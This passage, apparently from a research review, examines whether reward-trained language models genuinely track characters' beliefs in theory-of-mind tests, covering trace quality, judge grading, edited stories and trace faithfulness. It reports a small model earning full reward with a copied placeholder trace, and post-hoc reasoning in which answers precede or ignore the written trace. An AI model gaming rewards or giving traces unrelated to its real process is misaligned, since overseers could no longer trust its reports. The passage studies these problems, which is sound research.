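Lu and colleagues print what four of their trained models wrote about the tomato story, in which the correct answer is the red envelope.

| Model | Length of trace | Content of trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B-1M | About 160 words | Every move and departure, Ella's belief, Benjamin's private message | Red envelope (right) |
| 3B | About 55 words | What Ella last saw, a false statement about Benjamin, a chain of beliefs without him | Red envelope (right) |
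| 1.5B | 10 words | One statement about Gracie and Ella | Blue bathtub (wrong) |
| 0.5B | 3 words | Placeholder text from the prompt | Red envelope (right) |

The half-billion-parameter model's entire trace is "reasoning process here". The training prompt uses these words to show where the reasoning should go, and the model copied them. The response would still have earned the full reward in training.

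The 1.5-billion-parameter model writes only that Gracie thinks Ella thinks the tomato is in the blue bathtub, leaving out William and Benjamin. The bathtub is the last container in the text, but it is also where Ella believes the tomato is after Benjamin's message. The model may have used the last-container rule or answered a simpler question about Ella, but its ten-word trace is too short to show which.

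The 3-billion-parameter model starts correctly with Ella, who last saw the tomato in the red envelope. It then infers that the tomato was still there when Benjamin last saw it, although he had watched Mila move it to the bathtub. Its conclusion includes Gracie, William and Ella but not Benjamin. The answer is still right because Ella left first, so the envelope is correct whether or not the question includes Benjamin.

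The 7B-1M trace is much better. The model lists the moves in order, notes that Ella left before any of them, and dismisses Benjamin's message because it was private. But it then goes straight from Ella's belief to the full chain of four names, without working out what Gracie thinks William thinks or what William thinks Benjamin thinks. That step is valid here, again because Ella left first, so the trace is consistent with both real belief tracking and the earliest-departure rule.

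The same step can go wrong when the last person named isn't the first to leave. Zhong and colleagues print part of a trace from a model trained on Hi-ToM, in which Jack stays in a sunroom after someone moves beans to a red envelope. The model works out that Jack would think the beans are still in the envelope. Without checking what Nathan and Emma saw, it then concludes that Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks so.

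A ToMi story about a pumpkin shows even more clearly that a correct answer can accompany a faulty trace. Emily and Ava are in a dining room with a pumpkin in a basket. Ava goes to the study, and Emily moves the pumpkin to a bottle. The question is where Emily thinks Ava will search for the pumpkin, and the correct answer is the basket. The 3-billion-parameter model gives that answer, but justifies it with the false claim that the story mentions no other location for the pumpkin. The 7B-1M model mentions the move but places it before Ava's arrival in the study. It then reasons that Emily last saw the pumpkin in the bottle and answers "bottle", confusing what Emily knows with what Ava knows. Under Lu and colleagues' reward formula, the 3-billion-parameter model's response would score 3 and the 7B-1M model's would score −1.

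The 7B-1M model can also contradict itself and still answer correctly. In an ExploreToM story, Abigail, Kayla and Amelia are in a backstage tent, and nobody leaves. The question is in which room Abigail thinks Kayla will search for a black nylon backpack. The model writes that Abigail leaves before Kayla enters, then in the next sentence that Abigail does not leave. It still answers "the backstage tent", which is the only room in the story. The invented departure may come from Hi-ToM, where everybody leaves. The model did not make this mistake on the infilled version of the same story.

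### How other models grade the traces

Lu and colleagues picked these examples, so they can't show how common each kind of trace is. For a broader measure, they used GPT-4.1 to grade traces for 600 fourth-order questions. It gave each trace up to 10 points for logical coherence and up to 10 for factual alignment (agreement with the story). The overall score is the average of the two, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

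| Model | Coherence | Factual alignment | Overall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.61 | 7.92 | 0.826 | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.57 | 6.98 | 0.727 | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.37 | 5.20 | 0.528 | 30.5% |
| 7B-1M, untrained | 5.58 | 4.71 | 0.515 | 17.8% |
| 7B-1M, trained | 6.87 | 7.47 | 0.717 | 94.5% |
| 3B, untrained | 4.70 | 3.75 | 0.423 | 27.5% |
| 3B, trained | 6.24 | 5.72 | 0.598 | 88.2% |

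Training improved the 7B-1M model's traces, mainly in factual alignment, which rose by 2.8 points, while coherence rose by 1.3. After training, the model described the stories more accurately than GPT-4o but reasoned about them less coherently.

The 3-billion-parameter model's traces also improved while getting shorter. Its tomato trace contains a false step and omits a character, but it has real content. The word "collapse" therefore fits this model much less well than the two smallest, for which Lu and colleagues don't report grades.

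Across models, the grades don't predict accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the best traces but was right on only 58.7% of the questions, while the trained 3-billion-parameter model was right on 88.2% with traces that scored far lower. Part of the gap may come from Hi-ToM's conventions about who trusts whom. Models can learn these conventions in training, but the researchers left them out when they tested the untrained models. Without them, a model can reason sensibly and still give an answer that is marked wrong. The trained models may also get some of their accuracy from patterns that never appear in their traces.

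The judge also saw the correct answer, so it may have graded traces that reached that answer more generously. Training raised the 7B-1M model's accuracy from 17.8% to 94.5%. DeepSeek-V3's high score shows that the judge wasn't grading the answer alone, but such a bias could still explain some of the improvement in grades. Comparing grades only on questions that a model got right both before and after training would remove most of the problem.

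Zhong and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro as judges and averaged their scores on three scales. The second scale, which they call "faithfulness", measures whether a trace avoids inventing events that aren't in the story. Most researchers use the word to mean that a trace reflects the process that produced the answer.

| Dataset | Model | Logical consistency | Fidelity to the story | Efficiency |
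|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | Untrained | 4.2 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| OpenToM | Trained on it | 8.3 | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| ToMATO | Untrained | 5.4 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| ToMATO | Trained on it | 8.8 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ExploreToM | Untrained | 4.5 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| ExploreToM | Trained on it | 1.0 | 9.8 | 8.2 |

On the two datasets that had passed the audit for shortcuts, the traces became more logical and contained far fewer invented events. After training on ExploreToM, logical consistency fell to 1.0 while fidelity rose to 9.8, the highest score in the table. Zhong and colleagues explain that a trace of a few words is too short to contain invented events. It is also too short to contain reasoning, which is why its consistency is so low.

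The average of consistency and fidelity would have hidden this collapse, because it rises from 3.9 for the untrained model to 5.4 after training on ExploreToM. Lu and colleagues also report an average as their overall score, but their factual scale deducts points for missing details. Both components of the overall score rose for the 3-billion-parameter model, so its higher average doesn't hide a similar collapse.

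### Handing a trace to a second model

A trace that tracks beliefs correctly should help a second model answer the same question. Lu and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o-mini the story, the question and another model's trace. Since the last sentence of a trace usually contains the answer, they repeated the test with that sentence removed.

| Source of the trace | GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with the whole trace | Without the last sentence |
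|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | – |
| 3B, trained | 76.2% | 55.8% |
| 7B-1M, trained | 91.8% | 77.3% |

The 7B-1M model's traces still produced 76% of the original gain after their last sentences were removed, and the 3B model's traces produced 55%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the larger model had learned reusable reasoning. Oh and colleagues found a similar dependence on size when they gave GPT-4o-mini short if-then rules instead of free-form traces.

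Cutting the last sentence often doesn't remove the answer, which weakens the test. In the 7B-1M model's tomato trace, three earlier sentences state that Ella thinks the tomato is in the red envelope. Without its last sentence, the trace still mentions the envelope five times, the bathtub three times and the bucket once, so GPT-4o-mini could answer correctly by naming the container mentioned most often. The problem is clearer in the 3B model's trace, where the red envelope is the only container mentioned. GPT-4o-mini was right only 55.8% of the time with traces from the 3B model, so it evidently doesn't always copy, but the test can't measure how much of the gain comes from copying.

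Asking the second model a different question about the same story would be a fairer test. For example, the question could be where William thinks Gracie thinks the tomato is. The answer is the red bucket, where Gracie left it. The 7B-1M trace contains the facts needed to work this out. The 3B trace doesn't mention the bucket, and a model that copied from it would answer "red envelope". If traces helped as much with new questions as with the original ones, copying couldn't explain the benefit.

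Zhong and colleagues ran a similar test. They removed the final answer from each trace and gave the rest to the model as it was before training. Its accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7% on OpenToM and from 67.5% to 82.0% on ToMATO, about two-thirds of the gain from training on each dataset. This test has the same weakness, because any earlier statement of the answer remained in the trace.

The trained model scored 89.1% on OpenToM, 14 points more than the untrained model scored when given the trained model's reasoning. This missing third may be there because the untrained model is bad at turning a description into the dataset's labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for an attitude, or because the trained model also uses information that isn't in the trace. A breakdown by question type would help to decide between these explanations, because labels should cause little trouble on questions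 that ask for a location.

The reader may also accept whatever reasons it receives. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jev-ToM* with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and gives each one a probability instead of writing text. They attached a written reason to each option in 249 theory-of-mind questions that Jev had previously answered correctly. Some reasons supported the correct answer and others a wrong one.

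| What Jev received with the options | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reasons | 96.4% |
| Neutral text | 96.8% |
| Each reason attached to the answer it supports | 99.0% |
| The correct answer's reason and a wrong answer's reason swapped | 25.3% |

The extra text alone did not lower Jev's accuracy, but the swap made Jev miss questions it could answer unaided. On 1,554 questions that Jev had previously got wrong, properly attached reasons raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 71.0%. These reasons weren't traces from reward-trained models, and GPT-4o-mini may be less easily swayed by supplied text than Jev. Even so, a large gain from a hand-off may show only that the receiving model follows the text, without evaluating the reasoning. Measuring how often GPT-4o-mini repeated the 7B-1M model's wrong answers would help test this.

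Text can also help a reader even when its reasoning is wrong. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogRSI*, had a language model write general rules for answering theory-of-mind questions and keep the ones that raised accuracy. One rule was that a character in a room knows what happens there, which is false if the character is asleep. The researchers had two other models translate each rule into code, then ran the code on thousands of small stories with known answers. They counted a rule as invalid if both translations gave the same wrong answer in a situation the rule was meant to cover.

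Of the 330 rules that this method could classify, 286 (86.7%) were invalid. A rule's gain in accuracy didn't indicate whether it was valid. A single counterexample makes a rule invalid, so many sensible rules of thumb would also fail. The finding still matters for hand-off tests because it shows that helpful text about who knows what can contain false principles.

### Attention and errors

Zhong and colleagues also examined which sentences of the story the trained model attended to most as it wrote its trace and answer. In one OpenToM story, the question is how Matthew feels about what Grant did. The answer depends on two sentences, one establishing that Matthew loves bananas and wants them within reach, and the other describing somebody moving the banana away from him. The reward-trained model's attention concentrated on those two sentences. The untrained model's attention was more scattered,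 and the models trained to answer without reasoning focused on later, irrelevant parts of the story.

To check this on more stories, three PhD students marked the key sentences in 50 examples from OpenToM and 50 from ToMATO. The researchers kept the sentences that at least two students had marked and ranked all the sentences in each story by how much attention they received. In 89% of the examples, every key sentence was among the top three. (If there were more than three key sentences, capturing three was enough.)

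That is far better than chance. In a ten-sentence story with two key sentences, three sentences picked at random would include both only one time in 15. But Zhong and colleagues don't report the same figure for the untrained model or for the models trained without reasoning, so we can't tell from the 89% how much of this focus comes from reward training.

Attention shows where a model draws information from, but not what it does with that information. A model that writes "Grant moved the banana" in its trace has to draw on the sentence about the move, whether or not its answer depends on that sentence. The researchers also averaged attention over the last layer, which may be too late to affect the answer. In the model that Prakash and colleagues studied, the answer was already present in the activations well before that layer. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the mechanism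 and checking whether the answer changes. Sahin and colleagues did this by adjusting particular attention heads, but nobody appears to have done it in a model trained by reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind stories.

The three students also sorted the trained model's mistakes on OpenToM and ToMATO. About half came from losing track of the right character or object, for example by answering a second-order question as if it were first-order. The 1.5-billion-parameter model may have made the same mistake with Ella. In about 15% of the mistakes, the model reasoned correctly but chose a wrong option.

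Those cases are direct evidence that an answer may not follow from its trace. They are rare, since the model got about 11% of OpenToM questions wrong, and 15% of those is less than 2% of all questions. But the students looked only at wrong answers, so they could not have found the opposite mismatch, in which bad reasoning precedes a right answer, as with the 3-billion-parameter model and the pumpkin. Nobody has counted how often that happens in these models, although it matters more for deciding whether a high score reflects belief tracking.

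### Whether the trace produces the answer

Research on other tasks suggests that small models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models, including three that Lu and colleagues used, but without the reinforcement learning. They recorded the activations just before each trace began and tried to predict the final yes-or-no answer from them. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

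For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUC for predicting the answer was above 0.96 on questions about sports, anachronisms and social behaviour. The answer was harder to predict on logical deduction, where the AUC was 0.78 and writing out the reasoning raised accuracy from 78.4% to 88.6%.

Cox and colleagues then shifted the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. This often reversed the answer, and the traces changed to match. In one case, the model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it gave true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The 3-billion-parameter model's false statement about the pumpkin resembles the Messi example, and the 15% of errors in Zhong and colleagues' study resemble the conclusions that don't follow. These similarities are weak evidence, because a model that reasoned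 badly but reported its reasoning faithfully would make the same mistakes.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a signal recorded mid-trace may reflect only the words the model is about to write. Cox and colleagues avoided most of this problem by recording before the trace began. The same measurement on Lu and colleagues' trained models would show whether they already encode the container they will give as the answer when they start to write about Ella.

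Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, approached the question by changing the trace. They took problems that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the model still reaches the right answer, the faulty step didn't determine it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the error led to a wrong answer.

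| Test | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the written steps mattered more on the harder tests. The third model, which learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, recovered from most of the errors. Jia and Mu's figure for Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because people who checked a random sample put it at 24%. But the order of the three tests stayed the same.

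If this pattern holds for theory of mind, reward training may make traces less important as it raises accuracy. Hi-ToM is hard for a 7-billion-parameter model before reward training and fairly easy after it, and models trained without written reasoning do just as well as those trained with it. Traces are more likely to matter for OpenToM's second-order questions about exact locations, where reward-trained models scored 14 points higher with reasoning than without it.

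A flawed step also doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps how the statements in reasoning models' traces depend on one another. In its data, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, and another 6.0% led to a correct one. On theory-of-mind tasks, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models often picked the most likely answer from the list of options instead of working towards one. That could affect ToMATO, which is multiple choice, but Lu and colleagues' prompts contained no list of options.

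No published study seems to have edited a belief inside a theory-of-mind trace and checked whether the answer follows. The experiment would be simple to run with Jia and Mu's method:

1. In the 7B-1M model's tomato trace, change the statement about Ella so that she sees Mila move the tomato to the bathtub before leaving.
2. Delete the rest of the trace, so that later sentences can't restore the original belief, and have the model continue.
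3. In a separate run, change something that shouldn't matter, such as where William finally puts the tomato.

A model that relies on its written beliefs should answer "blue bathtub" after the change to Ella and "red envelope" after the change to William. If it answers "red envelope" both times, it isn't using what it wrote about Ella.

Even if a model's answers changed as expected when its trace was edited, that wouldn't prove that the model normally relies on the trace. Cox and colleagues found that replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Yet on the questions about anachronisms, a misleading trace reversed more than half of the answers in every model. An editing study would therefore also need to remove the trace, to test whether the model needs it to reach the same answer.

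The reverse inference, from an empty trace to an absence of tracking, isn't safe either. Language models can track simple beliefs in their activations without writing anything, as Prakash and colleagues showed. Lu and colleagues' scores give some idea of what their models can do silently. By the earlier calculation for one-chapter stories, the crudest rule for Hi-ToM, which always gives the object's location at the first departure, is right on 39%, 61%, 78% and 90% of questions at orders one to four. If a model also answered every factual question correctly, its overall score would be

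(100 + 39 + 61 + 78 + 90) / 5 = 73.6%.

The half-billion-parameter model, whose tomato trace was a placeholder, scored 70.8% overall and 85.8% on fourth-order questions. The crudest rule would give scores close to these, so this model need not be tracking anyone's beliefs. But the 7-billion-parameter model that learned from answers alone, and writes no trace, scored 87.3%. Even if it answered every factual question correctly, it must have answered about 84% of the belief questions correctly, compared with 67% for the crudest rule. This calculation ignores extra chapters and messages, but the 17-point gap suggests that the model takes account of who is in the question and when they left. It could do so by tracking beliefs or by applying the earliest-departure rule.

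## Tests with changed stories and changed questions

To test whether a model's answer depends on what the characters saw, researchers can edit the story, as in the variations on the tomato story, and check whether the answer changes only when the edit changes the belief in question. This is more direct evidence than a high score or a sensible trace, neither of which proves that the answer depends on what the characters saw.

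Researchers can also keep the story unchanged and ask for the same information in another form, as FANToM does with its six types of question.

### The popcorn bag

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) made this kind of test well known. In one of the original stories, a bag full of popcorn has a label that says "chocolate". Sam can't see inside the bag and reads the label. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to the correct completion, that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still assigned 95% to "chocolate". It assigned "chocolate" 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

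An irrelevant change could also alter the answer. In the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn" when Ullman had it complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating. An accidental double space in the story changed this to "chocolate".

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply.

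Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, turned Ullman's alterations into a dataset of 183 questions. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about a moved object, but 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on them instead of in them. An older GPT-3 model had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these alterations, respectively. All the original stories involved false beliefs, so a model could do well on them by always predicting a mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that models may learn to expect mistakes because people rarely write about characters whose beliefs are correct.

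A model can fail an altered story for reasons other than poor belief tracking. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story in small steps and found that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes later work in which spelling out such implications removed many of the errors.

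### Rewritten stories after reward training

Zhong and colleagues ran a test of this kind on reward-trained models. They had GPT-5 find the words that determined the correct answer, make a minimal edit that changed the answer, and check the result. One edit replaced "like" with "dislike".

On OpenToM, the model trained on answers alone scored 83.1% on the original stories and 66.0% on the rewritten ones. The model that learned from rewards with written reasoning scored 89.1% and 81.2%. On ToMATO, the first model fell from 87.9% to 73.8%, and the second fell from 90.0% to 85.3%.

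The size of the fall can be misleading. The untrained model went from 45.0% to 46.0% on OpenToM, but only because it was doing badly on both versions. Zhong and colleagues therefore also report a lower bound on flip consistency, which is the proportion of correctly answered original stories whose rewritten version the model also gets right. The correct answer differs between the two versions, so the model has to change its answer to get both right. If A is the accuracy on the original stories and R is the accuracy on the rewritten ones, the bound is

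(A + R − 1) / A.

It comes from assuming the worst about where the mistakes fall. Out of 100 pairs of stories, the answer-only model gets about 17 originals and 34 rewrites wrong. If no pair contains two mistakes, 51 pairs contain one, which leaves 49 pairs with both answers right. That is 49 of the 83 originals it answered correctly, or 0.59. The two calculations for OpenToM are

- Answers only: (0.831 + 0.660 − 1) / 0.831 = 0.59
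- Reward, with reasoning: (0.891 + 0.812 − 1) / 0.891 = 0.79

The same scores also give an upper bound, which Zhong and colleagues don't report. If the mistakes overlap as much as possible and R is no larger than A, every correctly answered rewrite belongs to a correctly answered original, so flip consistency is R / A. If R is larger than A, the upper bound is 1.

| Dataset | Model | Original | Rewritten | Flip consistency, at least | Flip consistency, at most (calculated) |
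|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | Untrained | 45.0% | 46.0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenToM | Answers only | 83.1% | 66.0% | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| OpenToM | Reward, with reasoning | 89.1% | 81.2% | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| ToMATO | Untrained | 69.0% | 68.0% | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| ToMATO | Answers only | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| ToMATO | Reward, with reasoning | 90.0% | 85.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |

On both datasets, the bottom of the reward-trained model's range is almost the same as the top of the answer-only model's range. The reward-trained model is therefore at least about as consistent as the answer-only model, and probably much more consistent.

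The calculation assumes that both accuracies come from the same set of pairs, but this isn't clear. The trained models' original scores are identical to their scores on the full test sets, but some stories may not allow a minimal rewrite. The untrained model's original scores differ slightly from its full-set scores of 46.4% and 67.5%. If GPT-5 rewrote only some of the stories, the bounds are approximate.

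The calculation also assumes that the answer key is right for both versions, and here the key depends on GPT-5. Zhong and colleagues inspected the reward-trained model's remaining errors and found that most came from edits that left the correct answer ambiguous. When they removed those pairs, the model's accuracy fell less. They don't mention doing the same for the answer-only model, which was tested on the same ambiguous edits.

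The gap between the two models is therefore more informative than the drop in each model's score. On OpenToM, the gap widens from 6 points on the original stories to 15 on the rewritten ones, and on ToMATO from 2 points to almost 12. This is good evidence that the answer-only model depends more on superficial cues. On a question with two possible answers, a model that gets the original right and the rewrite wrong has given the same answer both times, despite the edit.

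Correct answers after "like" is changed to "dislike" are weaker evidence of belief tracking. The edit alters a preference, and a model could answer correctly from that word alone, without tracking what the character saw. A test of belief tracking would need edits such as changing whether Sam notices Amy taking his rubber duck. Zhong and colleagues don't say how many of their edits were of this kind, and they don't break the results down by question type.

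The test didn't include the model trained with rewards but without reasoning, so we can't tell whether the robustness comes from the rewards or from the written reasoning. It also had no control set of GPT-5 rewrites that keep the correct answer. Such a set would show how much of each fall is due to GPT-5's wording.

### Why there is so little evidence of this kind

Zhong and colleagues' experiment appears to be the only published one that tests models trained by reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind tasks with both original and altered stories and compares the results. Oh and colleagues, for example, trained models from two families on four datasets, but their main results cover only unaltered questions.

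In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) put the alterations into the training data. Their dataset, ToMBench-Hard, has 800 multiple-choice questions written by experts, with changes in Ullman's style, such as events that a character doesn't observe. They used 700 for training and 100 for testing. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which had no training on these questions, scored 88% and 87% on the test set from Lu and colleagues' study but less than 61% on ToMBench-Hard. Human experts scored close to 90%.

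Wu and colleagues attribute the models' lower scores to shortcuts that work on the older questions. But ToMBench-Hard also covers emotions, desires and non-literal language, which the older test set doesn't, so its questions may be harder for other reasons. Comparing models' scores on each altered question and its original would separate these explanations. A high score after training on altered questions would be weaker evidence than Zhong and colleagues' result, because the model could have learned the alterations themselves.

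A better test would be easy to build from the templated datasets. The Hi-ToM script could change one event, such as having Ella come back before Benjamin leaves, and recompute the answer for every question. Researchers wouldn't need to trust GPT-5's edits, and they could count the pairs that a model gets right instead of estimating a range.

### The same conversations with different questions

Sarangi and Salam kept the type of conversation the same and changed the form of the question. They trained a model on two-choice FANToM questions about false beliefs. Its accuracy on such questions reached 91.5%, compared with 27.0% for the untrained model reasoning step by step. When asked to list everyone who knows a fact or could answer a question about it, the trained model scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

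The untrained model scored 27.0%, while random guessing would give about 50%. It therefore favored the wrong answer, perhaps because of the overlap in wording that Kim and colleagues built into the incorrect options. A model that learned only to reverse this preference would score 73% without tracking who had heard what. Sarangi and Salam tried to discourage such shortcuts by adding questions about true beliefs and facts to the training data.

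List questions are harder to get right, since one wrong name makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a conversation has four people and the model judges each one correctly 91.5% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole list right 0.915⁴ = 70% of the time. The strict scoring therefore explains part of the difference between 91.5% and 40.9%, but it doesn't explain why training didn't improve the results.

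The answers to the two kinds of list question can also be checked against each other. Only someone who knows the breed of Linda's dog can say what it is, so the list of people who know the fact should match the list of people who can answer the question.

| Model | Who knows the fact? | Who can answer the question? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning step by step | 38.0% | 48.0% | 43.0% |
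| Trained on FANToM | 43.4% | 38.3% | 40.9% |
| Trained on Hi-ToM | 41.6% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Trained on all three datasets | 48.8% | 34.8% | 41.8% |

Training on FANToM raised accuracy on one question by about 5 points and lowered it on the other by about 10. A model that had learned to work out who heard what should have improved on both. Training on two-choice questions may have made the model worse at writing lists, which would hide a real improvement. But the model trained on Hi-ToM was not trained to write lists either, and it did slightly better than the untrained model.

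Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model learned a fixed response to one type of question. This is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' more favourable result, because FANToM failed the audit for shortcuts, while OpenToM and ToMATO passed. Testing Zhong and colleagues' models on the same beliefs in a new question format would show whether better training data also prevents fixed responses.

### Removing the answer options

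Whether a question lists possible answers also shouldn't matter. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong and colleagues removed the 15 options from Hi-ToM questions and had models name the container themselves. The models had general training in reasoning but no further training on theory of mind.

| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9% | 69.1% |
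| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 48.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, not reasoning | 55.7% | 51.0% |

Reasoning lowers Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 8 points when the answer options are shown, but raises it by about 12 points when they are not. Comparing the model with and without reasoning in only one format would therefore give the wrong idea of whether reasoning helps.

Gong and colleagues attribute the lower scores to option matching, in which a model looks for reasons to support one of the listed answers instead of working out its own. In one of their examples, the model jumps between candidate answers when it has the options and goes through the events in order when it doesn't. Some models may also have run out of room before reaching an answer, because 15 options give them more to write about and the researchers limited responses to 2,048 tokens wherever they could.

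The proposed remedy, Think-to-Match, separates reasoning from choosing an option. The model first reasons without seeing the options, and the program cuts it off if it writes "wait" too many times. The program then shows the options, and the model picks the one that fits its conclusion.

Think-to-Match improved accuracy on Hi-ToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, a broad collection of multiple-choice questions about mental states. The answer to a Hi-ToM question is a container in the story, so a model can find it without seeing the options. But a question about why one girl smiles at another has many reasonable answers, and the model may settle on one that isn't listed. The options help to define such a question, so looking at them early isn't necessarily a shortcut.

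Sarangi and Salam used reinforcement learning to train their models on Hi-ToM questions that listed all 15 answer options. The models may have learned to use the list, and nobody has reported how well they answer without it.

### New versions of the altered stories

Leading models now often pass short tests in the style of Sally and Anne, though they remain below people on harder ones (*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, 2026). Some of this success could come from having seen the stories in training. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn therefore wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations (*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, 2026). In one, Jake finds a see-through shoe box labelled "nike shoes" that contains children's toys.

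The researchers tested four general reasoning models, including Anthropic's Claude, and Claude with its reasoning switched off. Each story had two questions. An answer earned 2 points if both it and the reasoning were correct, and 1 point if it came close or if the model corrected itself afterwards. They divided the scores by 2, so a perfect score is 1. The table shows the average score on the two questions for each story.

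| What the story changes | Claude, reasoning | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box is transparent | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| The character can't read the sign | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| A trusted friend says what is in the box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| The character wrote the false label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
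| The containers for a moved flower are transparent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The flower is on the containers, not in them | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A phone call announces the move | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The two flower stories themselves may partly explain why models fail on them. In the second, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. De Haan and colleagues expect Adu to see the flower at once, and suggest that models fail because they can't picture the scene. But their version omits Ullman's statement that the returning character looks around the room. If the question is where Adu will look as he walks in, "on the chest" is a defensible answer. However, Claude's reasoning summary calls the story "a classic false belief task", which suggests that the familiar plot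 influenced its answer.

On the other five stories, Claude averages 1.00 with reasoning and 0.70 without. The difference is large, but it comes from only ten answers in each mode. Without reasoning, Claude still got at least half marks on every answer. When Jake wrote the false label himself, for example, Claude first answered that he believed it, then gave the right answer when asked why. The follow-up question may have hinted that something was wrong, since Claude began its reply with "You're right to question this!"

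De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind. In their view, models can already solve these problems, but distracting details easily mislead them, and writing out their reasoning makes them more likely to find the solution. They draw on Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that reward training makes models better at finding answers they could already reach but doesn't enable them to solve new kinds of problem.

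This differs from the claim that reward training teaches a model to track beliefs, which would mean the model learns a procedure it didn't have before. De Haan and colleagues' experiment can't show which is right. Claude with reasoning and Claude without it are the same trained model, so comparing them measures the effect of writing before answering. The four reasoning models also had general training and, as far as is known, didn't have the narrow training on theory-of-mind stories that Lu and colleagues or Zhong and colleagues used.

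Some evidence suggests that the smaller models have part of the ability before reward training. Sahin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct handles false-belief stories without special training. In Zhong and colleagues' test, if the bound applies, at least 54% of the untrained model's correct answers on ToMATO were still correct after the rewrite. Reward training with reasoning raised that minimum to 84%, which could mean that the model became more reliable at something it could already do.

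De Haan and colleagues propose testing this by giving the model several attempts at each question before and after training and counting the questions it gets right at least once. If training only improves reliability, the untrained model should eventually solve most of the questions that the trained one solves. But guessing also succeeds eventually. Eight random guesses include the right answer 99.6% of the time when there are two options, and 42% of the time with Hi-ToM's fifteen. The test would be more convincing if an attempt counted only when the model answered correctly for both the original story and its rewritten version.

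## Whether longer reasoning improves accuracy

Models often do better at mathematics when they write longer traces. Researchers call this test-time scaling because the extra computation happens while the model is answering, not during training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes strong results with this approach on tasks such as competition mathematics. But *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that extra thinking raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 often exceeded a requested token limit on competition problems without a proportional gain in accuracy.

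Accuracy in belief tracking should also rise with reasoning length and then level off, because a complete record of the characters' beliefs has a limited size. The table for the tomato story has 35 entries, one for each of five characters at each of seven events. An average Hi-ToM story has about 26 lines, so with five characters its table would have about 130 entries and take about 1,300 tokens at ten tokens each. A much shorter trace has to leave entries out, although many of them don't matter for a given question, and a much longer one can only check or repeat what is already there.

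This prediction concerns the length of a trace. Two separate questions are whether a model should write a trace at all and whether training that lengthens traces improves belief tracking. The evidence supports different answers to these questions.

### Effort settings on four datasets

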